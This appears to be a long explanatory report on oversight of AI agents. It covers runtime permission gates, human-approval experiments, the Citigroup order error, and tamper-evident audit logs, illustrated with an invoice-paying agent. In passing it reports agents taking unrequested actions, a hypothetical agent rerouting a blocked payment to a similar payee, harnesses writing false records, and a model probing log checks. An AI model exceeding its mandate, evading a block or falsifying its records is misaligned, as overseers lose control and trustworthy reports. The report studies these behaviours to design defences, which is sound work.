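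Using context to refuse more actions is safer than using it to allow more, because an attacker who can influence the context can then cause only unnecessary refusals. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, builds a design around a similar asymmetry. Under a Runtime Assurance Contract, low confidence may reduce what an agent can do, but high confidence never excuses it from a required check. Each check is a gate that returns pass, fail or unknown, and the agent may act only if every gate that applies returns a pass:

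permit = (the policy selects "act") ∧ (gate₁ = pass) ∧ … ∧ (gateₙ = pass)

In Zabolotnii's example, an agent prepares a medication order. The patient's medication list is out of date, so the context gate fails and the agent has to refresh the list. The supervision gate then requires a qualified clinician who can respond before the deadline. The agent passes the order to the clinician, and if none is available in time, the system holds the order or stops. As with the approval of an exact payment, a later change to the order cancels the clinician's approval. Software that checked only permissions might have allowed every tool call, because the agent had permission to read the list and draft an order. The example is only illustrative, as Zabolotnii did not test the design in a clinic.

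The alternative is to add warning signs into a single score. One software vendor's documentation gives an example with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and blocks a message at 0.6. If the firm used those numbers for an unknown account, an unusual amount and a new supplier, a payment whose only warning sign was an unknown account would score 0.45 and go through. Zabolotnii proves that, when signs are simply present or absent and each sometimes appears alone, the score and the gates give the same result in every case only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Here that means a threshold of 0.25 or less, so any one sign would block the payment, just as it would with gates.

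### Measured results

Zabolotnii compared these methods on coding agents that propose changes to files. The first test used 174 constructed cases. Half were harmful changes, such as hiding a password in a file or disabling a software test, and half were acceptable. The second test used 124 cases, 79 of them harmful, written by an OpenAI model that had not seen the gates' code.

| Method | Harmful changes let through, first test (of 87) | Acceptable changes refused, first test (of 87) | Harmful changes let through, second test (of 79) |
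|---|---|---|---|
| Every gate must pass | 7, then 0 after repairs | 3, then 2 after repairs | 35 |
| Score, vendor's example settings | 80 | 0 | 78 |
| Score, best settings found afterwards | 7, then 0 after repairs | 3, then 2 after repairs | 35 |
| Permission check on the stated file path | 62 | 0 | Not reported |

The zero in the first row is weak evidence, because Zabolotnii repaired the gates using the same cases that had exposed their gaps. The second test is more informative. Some of its 35 misses were fake passwords that the scanner deliberately ignores, or changes outside what the gates were meant to detect, and two came from a fault in the test. That leaves 16 misses among 62 harmful changes, or about a quarter. The well-tuned score missed the same cases because it relied on the same detectors, and combining checks strictly does not help with a problem that none of them tests for.

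The permission check failed mostly because it checked only the file path the agent stated, not where the path led or what the file contained. A payment system would have the same flaw if it checked the supplier's name but not the account number.

The gates are less useful when they refuse acceptable changes. They refused 2 of 87 in the first test and 1 of 45 in the second, about 2% each time. If the invoice firm's dispatcher wrongly held payments at that rate, staff would review about 200 good payments a month, costing £1,200. This is only an illustration, because constructed coding cases cannot predict the rate for real invoices. Zabolotnii also did not measure delay or the cost of refusals in a working organisation.

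Two further tests covered sequences of steps. On 18 hand-written sequences, the full contract gave the intended result every time, while a version that accepted old checks and approvals after the details had changed got 13 right. On 72 attempts to merge software changes, the contract let through none of the 42 that should have waited or stopped, and refused none of the 30 acceptable ones. A separately written program following the same policy did equally well, so the result supports careful enforcement in general more than this particular design. Both programs received scripted reviewer responses, so the test could not show whether real reviewers would decide well.

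## Human approval as a control

The invoice firm's figures are based on the assumption that a reviewer catches 80% of wrong payments. The hundred payments above £7,500 contain £4,000 of errors in an average month and cost £600 to review, so the reviews pay for themselves only if reviewers catch at least 15% of the errors by value. The firm can measure how well approval works, as it can with any other control.

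An approver can stop a wrong payment only if they can see the action and its consequences, have time to check them, know the suppliers well enough to recognise an odd invoice, and have the power to refuse. For the £40,000 payment, they need to see which account will receive the money, whether that account has changed recently, and what the firm has already paid on the same order. The refusal also has to take effect. If the dispatcher released every held payment at 6 p.m., the payment would go out even if the reviewer was still checking the invoice.

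Doubts about whether people can effectively oversee automated decisions predate AI agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. Green argued that the policies therefore made flawed algorithms look acceptable, and that agencies should have to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

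### Experiments with planted errors

Several experiments provide evidence of that kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of permission prompts, the requests for approval that a coding agent makes before it runs a command. Paid testers worked through a session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave programmers code from an agent, some of it with faults that the automatic checks did not reveal. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had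 asked for.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Planted problem | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Hidden faults in code | 39% |
| *EduPanel* | Experts | Wrong ratings | 44% |
| Yan | 34 people approving every action | Actions nobody had requested | 60% |

All four rates are below the 80% that the firm assumes. At 14%, reviewing the large payments would cost £600 a month and prevent about £540 of losses, so the firm would do slightly better without the reviews. But nobody in these experiments was checking invoices or handling an employer's money. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI in real settings. The figures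 give the firm good reason to test its own reviewers, though they are unlikely to predict the results accurately.

People may also approve a planted problem deliberately. In Yan's experiment, 30 of the 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, although the user had not requested a call. Some of them probably thought the call was a good idea, in which case their approval gave the agent a new permission. They were warier about spending money, and only 11 approved a $25 airport lounge pass.

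The programmers knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, yet they missed 43 of the 71 hidden faults. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the fault and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For the firm, this suggests choosing reviewers who know its suppliers well and giving little weight to how confident they feel.

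Improving how an agent presents its work may help reviewers less than designers hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such designs, each with 12 people. The final design helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident than before. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In one case, a participant believed an agent's log that listed three items as added to a food order, but the basket contained only two.

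Reviewers can also notice a problem and do nothing about it. The experts in *EduPanel* tended to disagree with the planted errors, but they changed their own ratings in only 21% of those cases, compared with 17% when the AI was right. Sometimes the AI's answer changes the reviewer's mind. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The firm could guard against this by having reviewers read the invoice before they see the agent's proposed payment.

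### What people approve in everyday use

Anthropic reports that, outside the laboratory, users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate doesn't show how many unsafe commands users catch. If nearly all the commands were safe, approving 97% of them could be right, just as a perfect reviewer at the invoice firm would approve 99.9% of payments.

Other evidence suggests that many users have stopped reading the prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, although a plan may contain more to disagree with than a single command. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

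Anthropic argued for replacing approval prompts with an automated check. In its test, the check blocked 937 of 1,053 planted commands (89%). It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had let through, so adding human review would have raised the total to 943. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker because users were not randomly assigned to the two methods. Anthropic produced both comparisons and has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

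### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A warning that someone can override is also a request for approval. Citigroup's London-based trading company had such a control when one of its traders made an expensive mistake on 2 May 2022. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) both investigated.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the box for units instead of the one for value, creating a basket worth $444 billion. The trader checked one figure on the screen, which appeared correct. A price feed was unavailable, so the system had multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of by the price, and displayed −58,000,000.

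A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and that these stopped $248 billion of the orders. The trader overrode all the other warnings with one click. A second pop-up gave the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Later controls held back most of these orders, but Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after the first pop-up. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million.

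A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped every order. Citigroup had applied such a limit to its New York desk since 2013, and it introduced one for its London desk 11 days after the incident.

The case shows that a warning achieves little when people can dismiss it without reading it, and that a long list can hide the one fact that matters. The invoice firm would do better to show its reviewer a single line, such as "This is 50 times the usual payment to this supplier", and to have the dispatcher refuse absurd amounts outright. The case is not evidence about AI, because the same person made the error and dismissed the warnings, and nobody was reviewing a machine's proposal. It also gives no failure rate, since regulators rarely write about mistaken orders that a warning stopped.

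### A thousand payments between errors

The invoice firm's reviewer has a different problem from the trader's, because errors are rare. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the 100 large payments a month will include a wrong one about every ten months, and the chance of a whole year without one is 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or 30%. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 99.9% of the time and could go most of a year without a visible mistake, so their record would look almost the same as a careful reviewer's.

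Even careful people also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with artificial baggage searches in which cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect. Researchers have long explained it by saying that searchers become more willing to answer "nothing there", but *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that searchers mentally disengage more often when targets are rare. Anthropic's testers showed a similar pattern, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

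Reading an invoice is different from searching an image, so the effect may differ in size. But the firm's errors are ten times rarer than the targets in the 1% condition. If the firm measured its 80% catch rate in a training exercise where half the invoices were wrong, the rate in daily work is probably lower.

### Measuring the catch rate

The firm can measure a reviewer's catch rate in daily work by mixing false payments with the real ones in the reviewer's queue. Each false payment has a known fault, such as a changed account number or a repeated invoice. The dispatcher holds a list of the false payments and never sends them, even if the reviewer approves them. The catch rate is the number of false payments refused divided by the number planted.

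Suppose the firm wants to know whether a reviewer catches 80% of errors or only 50%. It plants n errors and sets a pass mark of m. A reviewer who catches each error with probability p passes with this probability:

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to n

The more planted errors a test contains, the less likely it is that chance alone will lead a weak reviewer to pass or a good one to fail.

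| Errors planted | Pass mark | Chance that a 50% reviewer passes | Chance that an 80% reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 12% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 9% |
| 40 | 27 | 2% | 2% |

Twenty planted errors are enough for most purposes. Reviewing them costs £120 at £6 each, and the test takes ten months if the firm plants two a month. Waiting for 20 real errors among the large payments would take nearly 17 years, and the firm might never hear about some of those the reviewer missed. The test gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 16 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for the reviewer's true detection rate runs from about 56% to 94%.

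The firm also has to count the good payments that the reviewer refuses, because someone who refused everything would catch every planted error. The experts in *EduPanel* wrongly flagged 10% of correct ratings. At that rate, a payment reviewer would hold up about ten good payments a month. The planted errors should also resemble real ones, because obvious fakes will make the reviewer seem better at catching errors than they are.

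Planting two errors a month raises the share of wrong payments in the queue from 0.1% to about 2%, which may make the reviewer more alert. This does no harm if the firm keeps planting errors, because the reviewer checks real payments under the same conditions. If the firm stops after the test, the catch rate may fall.

Planted errors have a mixed record of improving reviewers' performance. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

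A second reviewer may therefore be the better remedy where the first is weak. A second review of each of the hundred large payments would cost another £600 a month. If both reviewers catch 80% of errors and miss errors independently, the second prevents another £640 of losses, which barely covers the cost. If both catch only 50%, the second prevents another £1,000. The gain is smaller if they tend to miss the same errors, as they would if both relied on the same faulty screen.

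### What the law asks of a reviewer

For decisions about people, the quality of the review can determine which legal rules apply. Under EU regulators' 2018 guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, by adding token human involvement. In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This part of the Act took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*).

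The draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains what "meaningful" requires. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take account of the relevant data.

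The requirement for human involvement applies to every decision, and the organisation should record how the person was involved. Spot checks are insufficient because unchecked decisions remain solely automated. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because it happens long before anyone decides a particular case.

The consultation on this draft closed on 29 May 2026. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

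UK law does not generally require a human reviewer. For example, an organisation can let software refuse a credit application if it meets the conditions for automated decisions and provides the required safeguards, including a way to contest the result. It cannot avoid those safeguards by having someone click "approve" without meaningful involvement in the decision. The guidance sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, but passing a test with planted errors is better evidence of meaningful involvement than a job description.

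Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, which affected the radiologists. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some law enforcement, migration and border uses.

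Article 14 sets no error rate either, so a system could have every required feature and still have reviewers who miss most mistakes. Being aware of automation bias does not eliminate it. The invoice agent falls outside both sets of rules when it pays companies, but the ICO's five criteria would still be a sensible checklist for its reviewers.

### Approving each payment or a batch

The firm can ask a person to approve each payment or a defined batch, meaning a fixed list of payments with a stated total and an expiry date.

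Individual approval suits payments that are large and hard to reverse. The reviewer can compare one invoice with one account number, and a refusal delays only that payment. Each approval also leaves clear evidence that a named person approved a specific supplier and amount. The method is weaker when one person has to review many payments. Someone who reviewed all 10,000 would see a thousand correct payments for each error, and would soon have good reason to expect the next one to be correct.

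Batch approval makes sense where individual review costs more than it saves. The 900 payments between £1,000 and £7,500 contain about £2,700 of errors a month, and reviewing each one would cost £5,400. Reviewing the whole batch in the time it takes to do ten single reviews would cost £60. The reviewer could check the total, the new suppliers, the changed accounts and the payments that differ most from last month's. This pays for itself if it prevents just over 2% of the losses, and it may also reveal a fault that affects the whole file.

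Someone who approves a batch of payments has not examined each one, and an assessor should not treat the approval as if they had. For significant decisions about people, the ICO's objection to spot checks suggests that approving a list of 900 benefit refusals would not count as meaningful involvement in each decision. A batch summary also has to show prominently the information a reviewer needs to catch an error. Citigroup's trader was in effect approving a batch, and the total on the final screen was more than 3,000 times the intended sale.

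People can also approve actions in advance by setting standing rules. In Yan's experiment, a group of 35 people set such rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them later. Standing rules save little attention if most of them are set to "ask". The group then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, and blocked 40% of such actions overall, compared with 60% in the group that was asked to approve each action. Late in recruitment, Yan added people to the rules group without random assignment, so the difference could partly reflect who joined it.

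The firm could therefore have a person approve each of the 100 largest payments and the 900 middle ones as a batch, and let fixed rules settle the 9,000 small ones with a brief check of each file.

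## Records that show what was done

After a reviewer approves the £40,000 payment and the dispatcher sends it, the firm's software might record only this:

> 2026-03-12 14:41 payment sent, success

The log line could be of some use to a programmer looking for a fault that afternoon, but it does not identify the supplier, the amount or anyone responsible, so it would not help a board member who asks about the payment a year later.

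### From a log line to an evidence record

An evidence record adds the missing details in fixed fields, so that people and programs can find them. For this payment, it might contain the following.

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Action number | Payment 4,103 | Which entries in other systems concern this payment? |
| Agent | Invoice agent, running copy 3 | Who or what acted? |
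| Principal | The firm, through the finance director | On whose behalf? |
| Grant | Approved suppliers, review above £7,500, until 31 March | With what authority, and within what limits? |
| Exact action | £40,000 from the operating account to supplier X's account on file | What did the agent ask to do? |
| Purpose | Settle an invoice that matches an order | Was this part of the agent's job? |
| Inputs | Supplier file as of that morning, plus invoice text marked as untrusted | What information could have influenced the action? |
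| Decision | Held at 14:10 under the £7,500 rule, allowed at 14:41 | Did the payment satisfy the rules at that moment? |
| Approval | Reviewer's name, 14:40, fingerprint of the payment | Who approved exactly this? |
| Result | The bank's reference number | What happened outside the firm? |

Horishita lists most of these fields and illustrates them with a simplified record for an agent that orders office supplies under a $1,000 limit. The example shows that a long record can easily omit something important. It includes the limit but not the amount of the order, so nobody could check whether the order was within the limit. The agent has authority to "prepare" a purchase order, but the action is to "create" one, and it is unclear from the record whether authority to prepare an order includes authority to create it. The result is "allowed after approval", with no reference to the approval itself.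 Horishita offered this as an illustration and planned a proper schema for later.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) state in *Auditable Agents* that an assessor cannot decide whether a system complied with a policy if compliance depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, however many events the system logged. They treat "undecidable" as a third result alongside "comply" and "violate". The firm can therefore list the fields needed to test each of its control requirements.

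### Payments that did not happen

A log that records only completed actions, such as payments, can make a suspicious sequence look normal. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check stops an agent from sending an email. The agent rewrites the email, and a person approves the second attempt. An assessor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule.

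Suppose the invoice agent requests a payment of £40,000 to X Holdings, and the dispatcher blocks it because that company is not on the approved list. Two minutes later, the agent requests payment of the same invoice to X Limited, which is on the list. The second payment satisfies every rule, but somebody should find out why the agent changed the payee. To do that, they need a record of the blocked request, the rule that triggered the block and a common number linking the two attempts.

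Attempts can also end without a refusal. The agent may abandon a task, an approval request may expire, or the connection may fail before the bank replies. In the last case, the firm should record the result as unknown, because the bank may already have made the payment. Recording it as a failure could lead the agent to pay again.

Nian and colleagues warn that a missing entry can mean either that nothing happened or that nobody recorded it. They suggest marking the start and end of each phase. If the dispatcher writes an opening entry before it contacts the bank and a closing entry afterwards, staff can look for an opening entry with no closing entry and check that payment on the bank's statement.

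### How three designs differ

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) describes a system in which one component decides on an action and four others enforce the decision on the network, user identities, computers and data. The proposed record has six parts: the full chain of delegation, the decision, the policy clauses behind it, a report from each enforcement component, links to related records, and a cryptographic seal. Nian and colleagues take a wider view and give five dimensions for judging the records of a whole run.

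| | AAEF's example event | Five-Plane record | *Auditable Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One action | One decision and its enforcement | A whole run |
| Authority | Principal, scope and limits | Every step of the delegation, with the powers passed on | Whether an assessor can trace the full chain of responsibility |
| Context | Trusted inputs used, untrusted inputs excluded | Links to earlier and later records | Whether retries, approvals and handovers appear |
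| Compliance | Decision, policy and result | Policy clauses, and whether each component did its part | Whether the records are enough to decide |
| Protection against changes | None shown | Signature and chain | A scale from no protection to signed entries |

The remaining dimension in *Auditable Agents* is whether a reader can recover what the agent did. An entry fails this test if it records that the agent queried a database but not what the query contained.

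For the invoice firm, AAEF's most useful addition is the list of inputs, because it would help an assessor trace a payment back to a malicious invoice. Tallam's most useful addition is the report from each enforcement component. If the dispatcher refused a payment but the bank connection sent it anyway, an assessor who saw only the record of the decision could wrongly conclude that the payment had been stopped.

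Tallam says that running a recorded decision through the policy again should reproduce it. But the decision procedure also depends on earlier events in the session, which are not among the record's six parts. The firm has the same problem with its £60,000 hourly cap. An assessor can't check a decision made under the cap without knowing the running total at the time, so the dispatcher should record that too.

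Tallam also wants records to remain useful when some are missing. If the firm loses the record of a sub-agent's payment but still has the grant that limited it to one supplier and £40,000, an assessor can still work out the most the sub-agent could have paid, provided the limit was enforced. In Tallam's tests on 1,000 synthetic workflows, reconstructions from incomplete records never ruled out an action that had taken place.

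### How tamper evidence works

Tamper evidence makes later changes to a record detectable, though it does not prevent them. It usually has four parts.

1. **Hashing.** A hash function turns a record into a short code, the digital fingerprint that already ties each approval to its payment. Changing one digit of the record produces a different code.
2. **Chaining.** The code for each entry also covers the code before it: hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁). If someone changes the amount in entry 100, its code no longer matches, and neither does any later one.
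3. **Signing.** The dispatcher signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This exposes changes by a person who can edit the log but does not have the secret key.
4. **A checkpoint held by someone else.** The firm regularly sends the latest code and the number of entries to an outside party, such as its auditor.

The checkpoint matters because someone who controls the whole logging system can rebuild the chain after changing it. Removing the newest entries is even harder to detect because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. An auditor who holds yesterday's code and entry count can detect both changes without seeing any of the payments. Entries made since the last checkpoint can still be changed or removed undetected. This affects up to about 455 payments with daily checkpoints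 and about 57 with hourly ones.

The outside party has to be independent of whoever runs the agent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) says that if the agent's operator also controls a tamper-evident log, readers still have to trust that operator. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) says the integrity checks on Amazon's cloud logs similarly depend on trusting Amazon. That may be acceptable to most customers, but not to one in a dispute with Amazon.

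Many systems arrange the codes in a tree instead of a single line. The firm could then prove to a supplier that one payment is among the month's 10,000 by disclosing about 14 codes, without revealing the other payments.

None of this shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the log is complete. Zhao proves that a party's own log cannot show that nothing is missing from it.

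### Testing a log against a second one

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this limitation matters for coding agents. They studied the harness, which is the software that runs an agent, calls its tools and usually writes the only record of what happened. They added a hash chain to the record of one harness, aider, and made the harness write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain check, but a log kept outside the harness showed that they were false.

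The chain worked as designed, because nobody changed the records after the harness wrote them. Detecting the false entries required a second account of the same events. Dai and colleagues' outside log, which they call a ledger, records the messages between the harness and the model, the programs the harness starts and the files it changes. A separate program compares the two accounts, treating events found only in the ledger as omissions from the harness's record and entries found only in that record as additions or changes.

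They then tested the method on records with a single alteration each, and compared it with careful reading by AI models and people.

| Method | Altered records detected | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger, records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 after later adjustments |
| Ledger, with rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Most accurate AI reader | 49% | 5% |
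| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

The second row is the strongest evidence because Dai and colleagues could not have fitted the rules to records that did not yet exist. In the first row, they had already read the records when they wrote some of the exceptions that reduced the false alarms.

The ledger also revealed omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, sometimes rejected a model's reply without recording the reply or the rejection. As a result, the records of 19 of 28 runs with one company's model were missing tool calls, although each record looked complete.

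AI readers given the record identified the fault in the code in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when given only the final code. But they overestimated the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. A firm that uses a model to review its logs should therefore check where the evidence came from, even if the conclusion is convincing.

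Dai and colleagues also asked a model that knew the checking rules to try to get 100 false entries past them. It succeeded 35 times, all through one gap. They closed the gap with a one-line change, and the revised check caught all 50 attempts in the second round. In another test, the harness gave the model a false test result and wrote the same result in its own record. The ledger's copy of the messages therefore also contained the false result, but its separate record of how the test program ended exposed all 11 cases.

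The method depends on an honest operator and on a harness that cannot bypass or edit the ledger. Someone who controlled the ledger could falsify it, though the model provider's copies could reveal this. In one set of runs, the provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger. The experiments covered five coding harnesses and 14 tasks of at most seven minutes each, so they give no detection rate for payment systems. A second record still seems worth having, and none of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept one that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

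The bank's own statement gives the invoice firm a second record of completed payments, but it does not show which requests the dispatcher refused. To record those, the firm needs a separate log of the agent's requests, kept by a component that neither the agent nor the dispatcher can alter.

### Recording why someone decided

A true and complete record of events may still not explain a decision. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examines what to record when the facts or rules left room for doubt. Most of the firm's payments need only an event record. But suppose supplier X claims £40,000 for installing a machine, the site manager says the work is only half finished, and the finance director decides to pay in full. An event record could include all of this without the director's reasons for paying.

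Brandes argues that a reader should be able to use the record to explain the decision, know its limits, work through it again and challenge it. These four uses lead to ten questions.

| Question | Use | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| What was claimed, and by whom? | Explain, repeat, challenge | Supplier X claims £40,000 |
| Why was it not already settled? | Explain, limit | The site manager disputes that the work is finished |
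| What material was considered? | Explain, repeat, challenge | The contract, photographs and the manager's report |
| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | The finance director |
| Under which rule, and how was it applied? | Explain, repeat, challenge | The contract makes payment due on delivery of the machine, which the photographs show |
| What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | All four | Pay this invoice in full by 31 March |
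| What does the decision not establish? | Limit | That the installation is satisfactory |
| What must remain true? | Limit, challenge | The supplier is still due to finish by 30 April |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | Repeat | Yes, apart from the judgement about the photographs |
| How can someone challenge it? | Challenge | The site manager can take new evidence to the chief executive |

Brandes separates four properties of such a record. Conformance means the record has the required structure, which software can check. Adequacy means the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader must judge. Fidelity means the record is true, which must be checked against evidence from outside it. Merits concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but it can still describe a bad decision. If the contract actually made payment due on completion, a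 good record of the finance director's reasoning would help someone find the mistake.

To test the software checks, Brandes took three invented records and made 164 copies, each with one defect. The basic format check rejected the 51 copies with a missing section and accepted the other 113, which had blank fields, missing details or inconsistencies. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank. Three additional checks caught the remaining defects, but Brandes designed both the checks and the defects, so the results are little evidence of how the checks would perform on real records.

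The sample records supplied with Brandes's format passed all four checks, although those for five unrelated kinds of decision used identical text to explain how to challenge the decision. A deliberately false record also passed, so passing the checks does not show that a record is accurate.

Brandes also applied the ten questions to the public database of decisions that online platforms must report under the EU's Digital Services Act. The database's format has room to answer four questions fully and two partly. In a sample of 25 statements, one from each of 25 platforms, 18 lacked an explanation of why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the required field for facts with the French word for "empty", which shows that making a field mandatory does not guarantee an answer. None of the 25 included instructions for challenging the decision. The law requires that information in the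 notice sent to the user, but the public database has no field for it. The sample is small, and a language model coded it before Brandes checked the results.

### The Post Office cases

Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied for the UK Post Office's branches. Faults in the system created apparent shortfalls, and prosecutors used its records to accuse the people who ran the branches of theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash convictions that relied on the system.

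For part of this period, the law in England and Wales made such cases harder to defend. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed it in 1999, leaving courts to presume that a computer was working unless evidence showed otherwise. The defendants needed evidence of faults, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held it. BCS, the professional body for IT, told a government consultation that defendants in cases like Horizon had struggled to obtain system logs and error reports, as Computer Weekly reported.

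The same could happen on a smaller scale at the invoice firm. If the firm accused a clerk of diverting £40,000 based on the dispatcher's log, the clerk would need to see the dispatcher's error reports, the history of changes to its code and the bank's own records. Even a perfect hash chain would not reveal that the dispatcher had recorded the wrong clerk's name.

Reform has been slow. The government called for evidence in January 2025. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed replacing the presumption with a reliability test when a party reasonably challenges computer evidence, but she withdrew the amendment after ministers engaged with the issue. Lord Arbuthnot said he understood that the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). He also cited a ministerial letter describing stricter requirements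 in France, Germany and India, and said their criminal courts had not ground to a halt.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that it approved draft rules on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with interested peers. The draft rules are meant to improve how courts handle such evidence, and would not abolish the presumption that computers work correctly. The committee was worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove this in every case. It signed a set of rule changes in June, but its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) do not mention computer evidence.

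The committee's worry is reasonable because courts rely on computer records in very many routine cases. A duty to disclose known faults, error reports and software changes when a defendant raises a credible doubt would be much less burdensome than requiring proof in every case. It would also address the imbalance that harmed the Horizon defendants.

### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The duty will apply from December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

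Article 12 of the EU AI Act leaves most of the detail about logs open. For remote biometric identification, it lists some minimum contents, including the times of each use and the people who verified the result. But Zhao notes that the article does not specify which records, written by whom, would settle a claim about a system's behaviour. A provider could comply and still have only its own account of what happened. Other articles require providers and users to keep logs under their control for at least six months, but logs deleted after six months could not be used to answer a board member's question a year later.

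Technical standards may fill some of the gaps. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing a standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, and European bodies are working on requirements to support the Act. The invoice agent is not a high-risk system under the Act, so the firm has to set its own requirements.

### What good records cost

The invoice firm should need little extra computing time or storage. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. At that rate, 10,000 payments a month would take an extra 83 seconds in total. In one set of Dai and colleagues' runs, the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, partly because some files were stored more than once. If each payment record were 10 kilobytes, the firm would need 100 megabytes a month for the records and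 about 278 megabytes for a ledger at that ratio.

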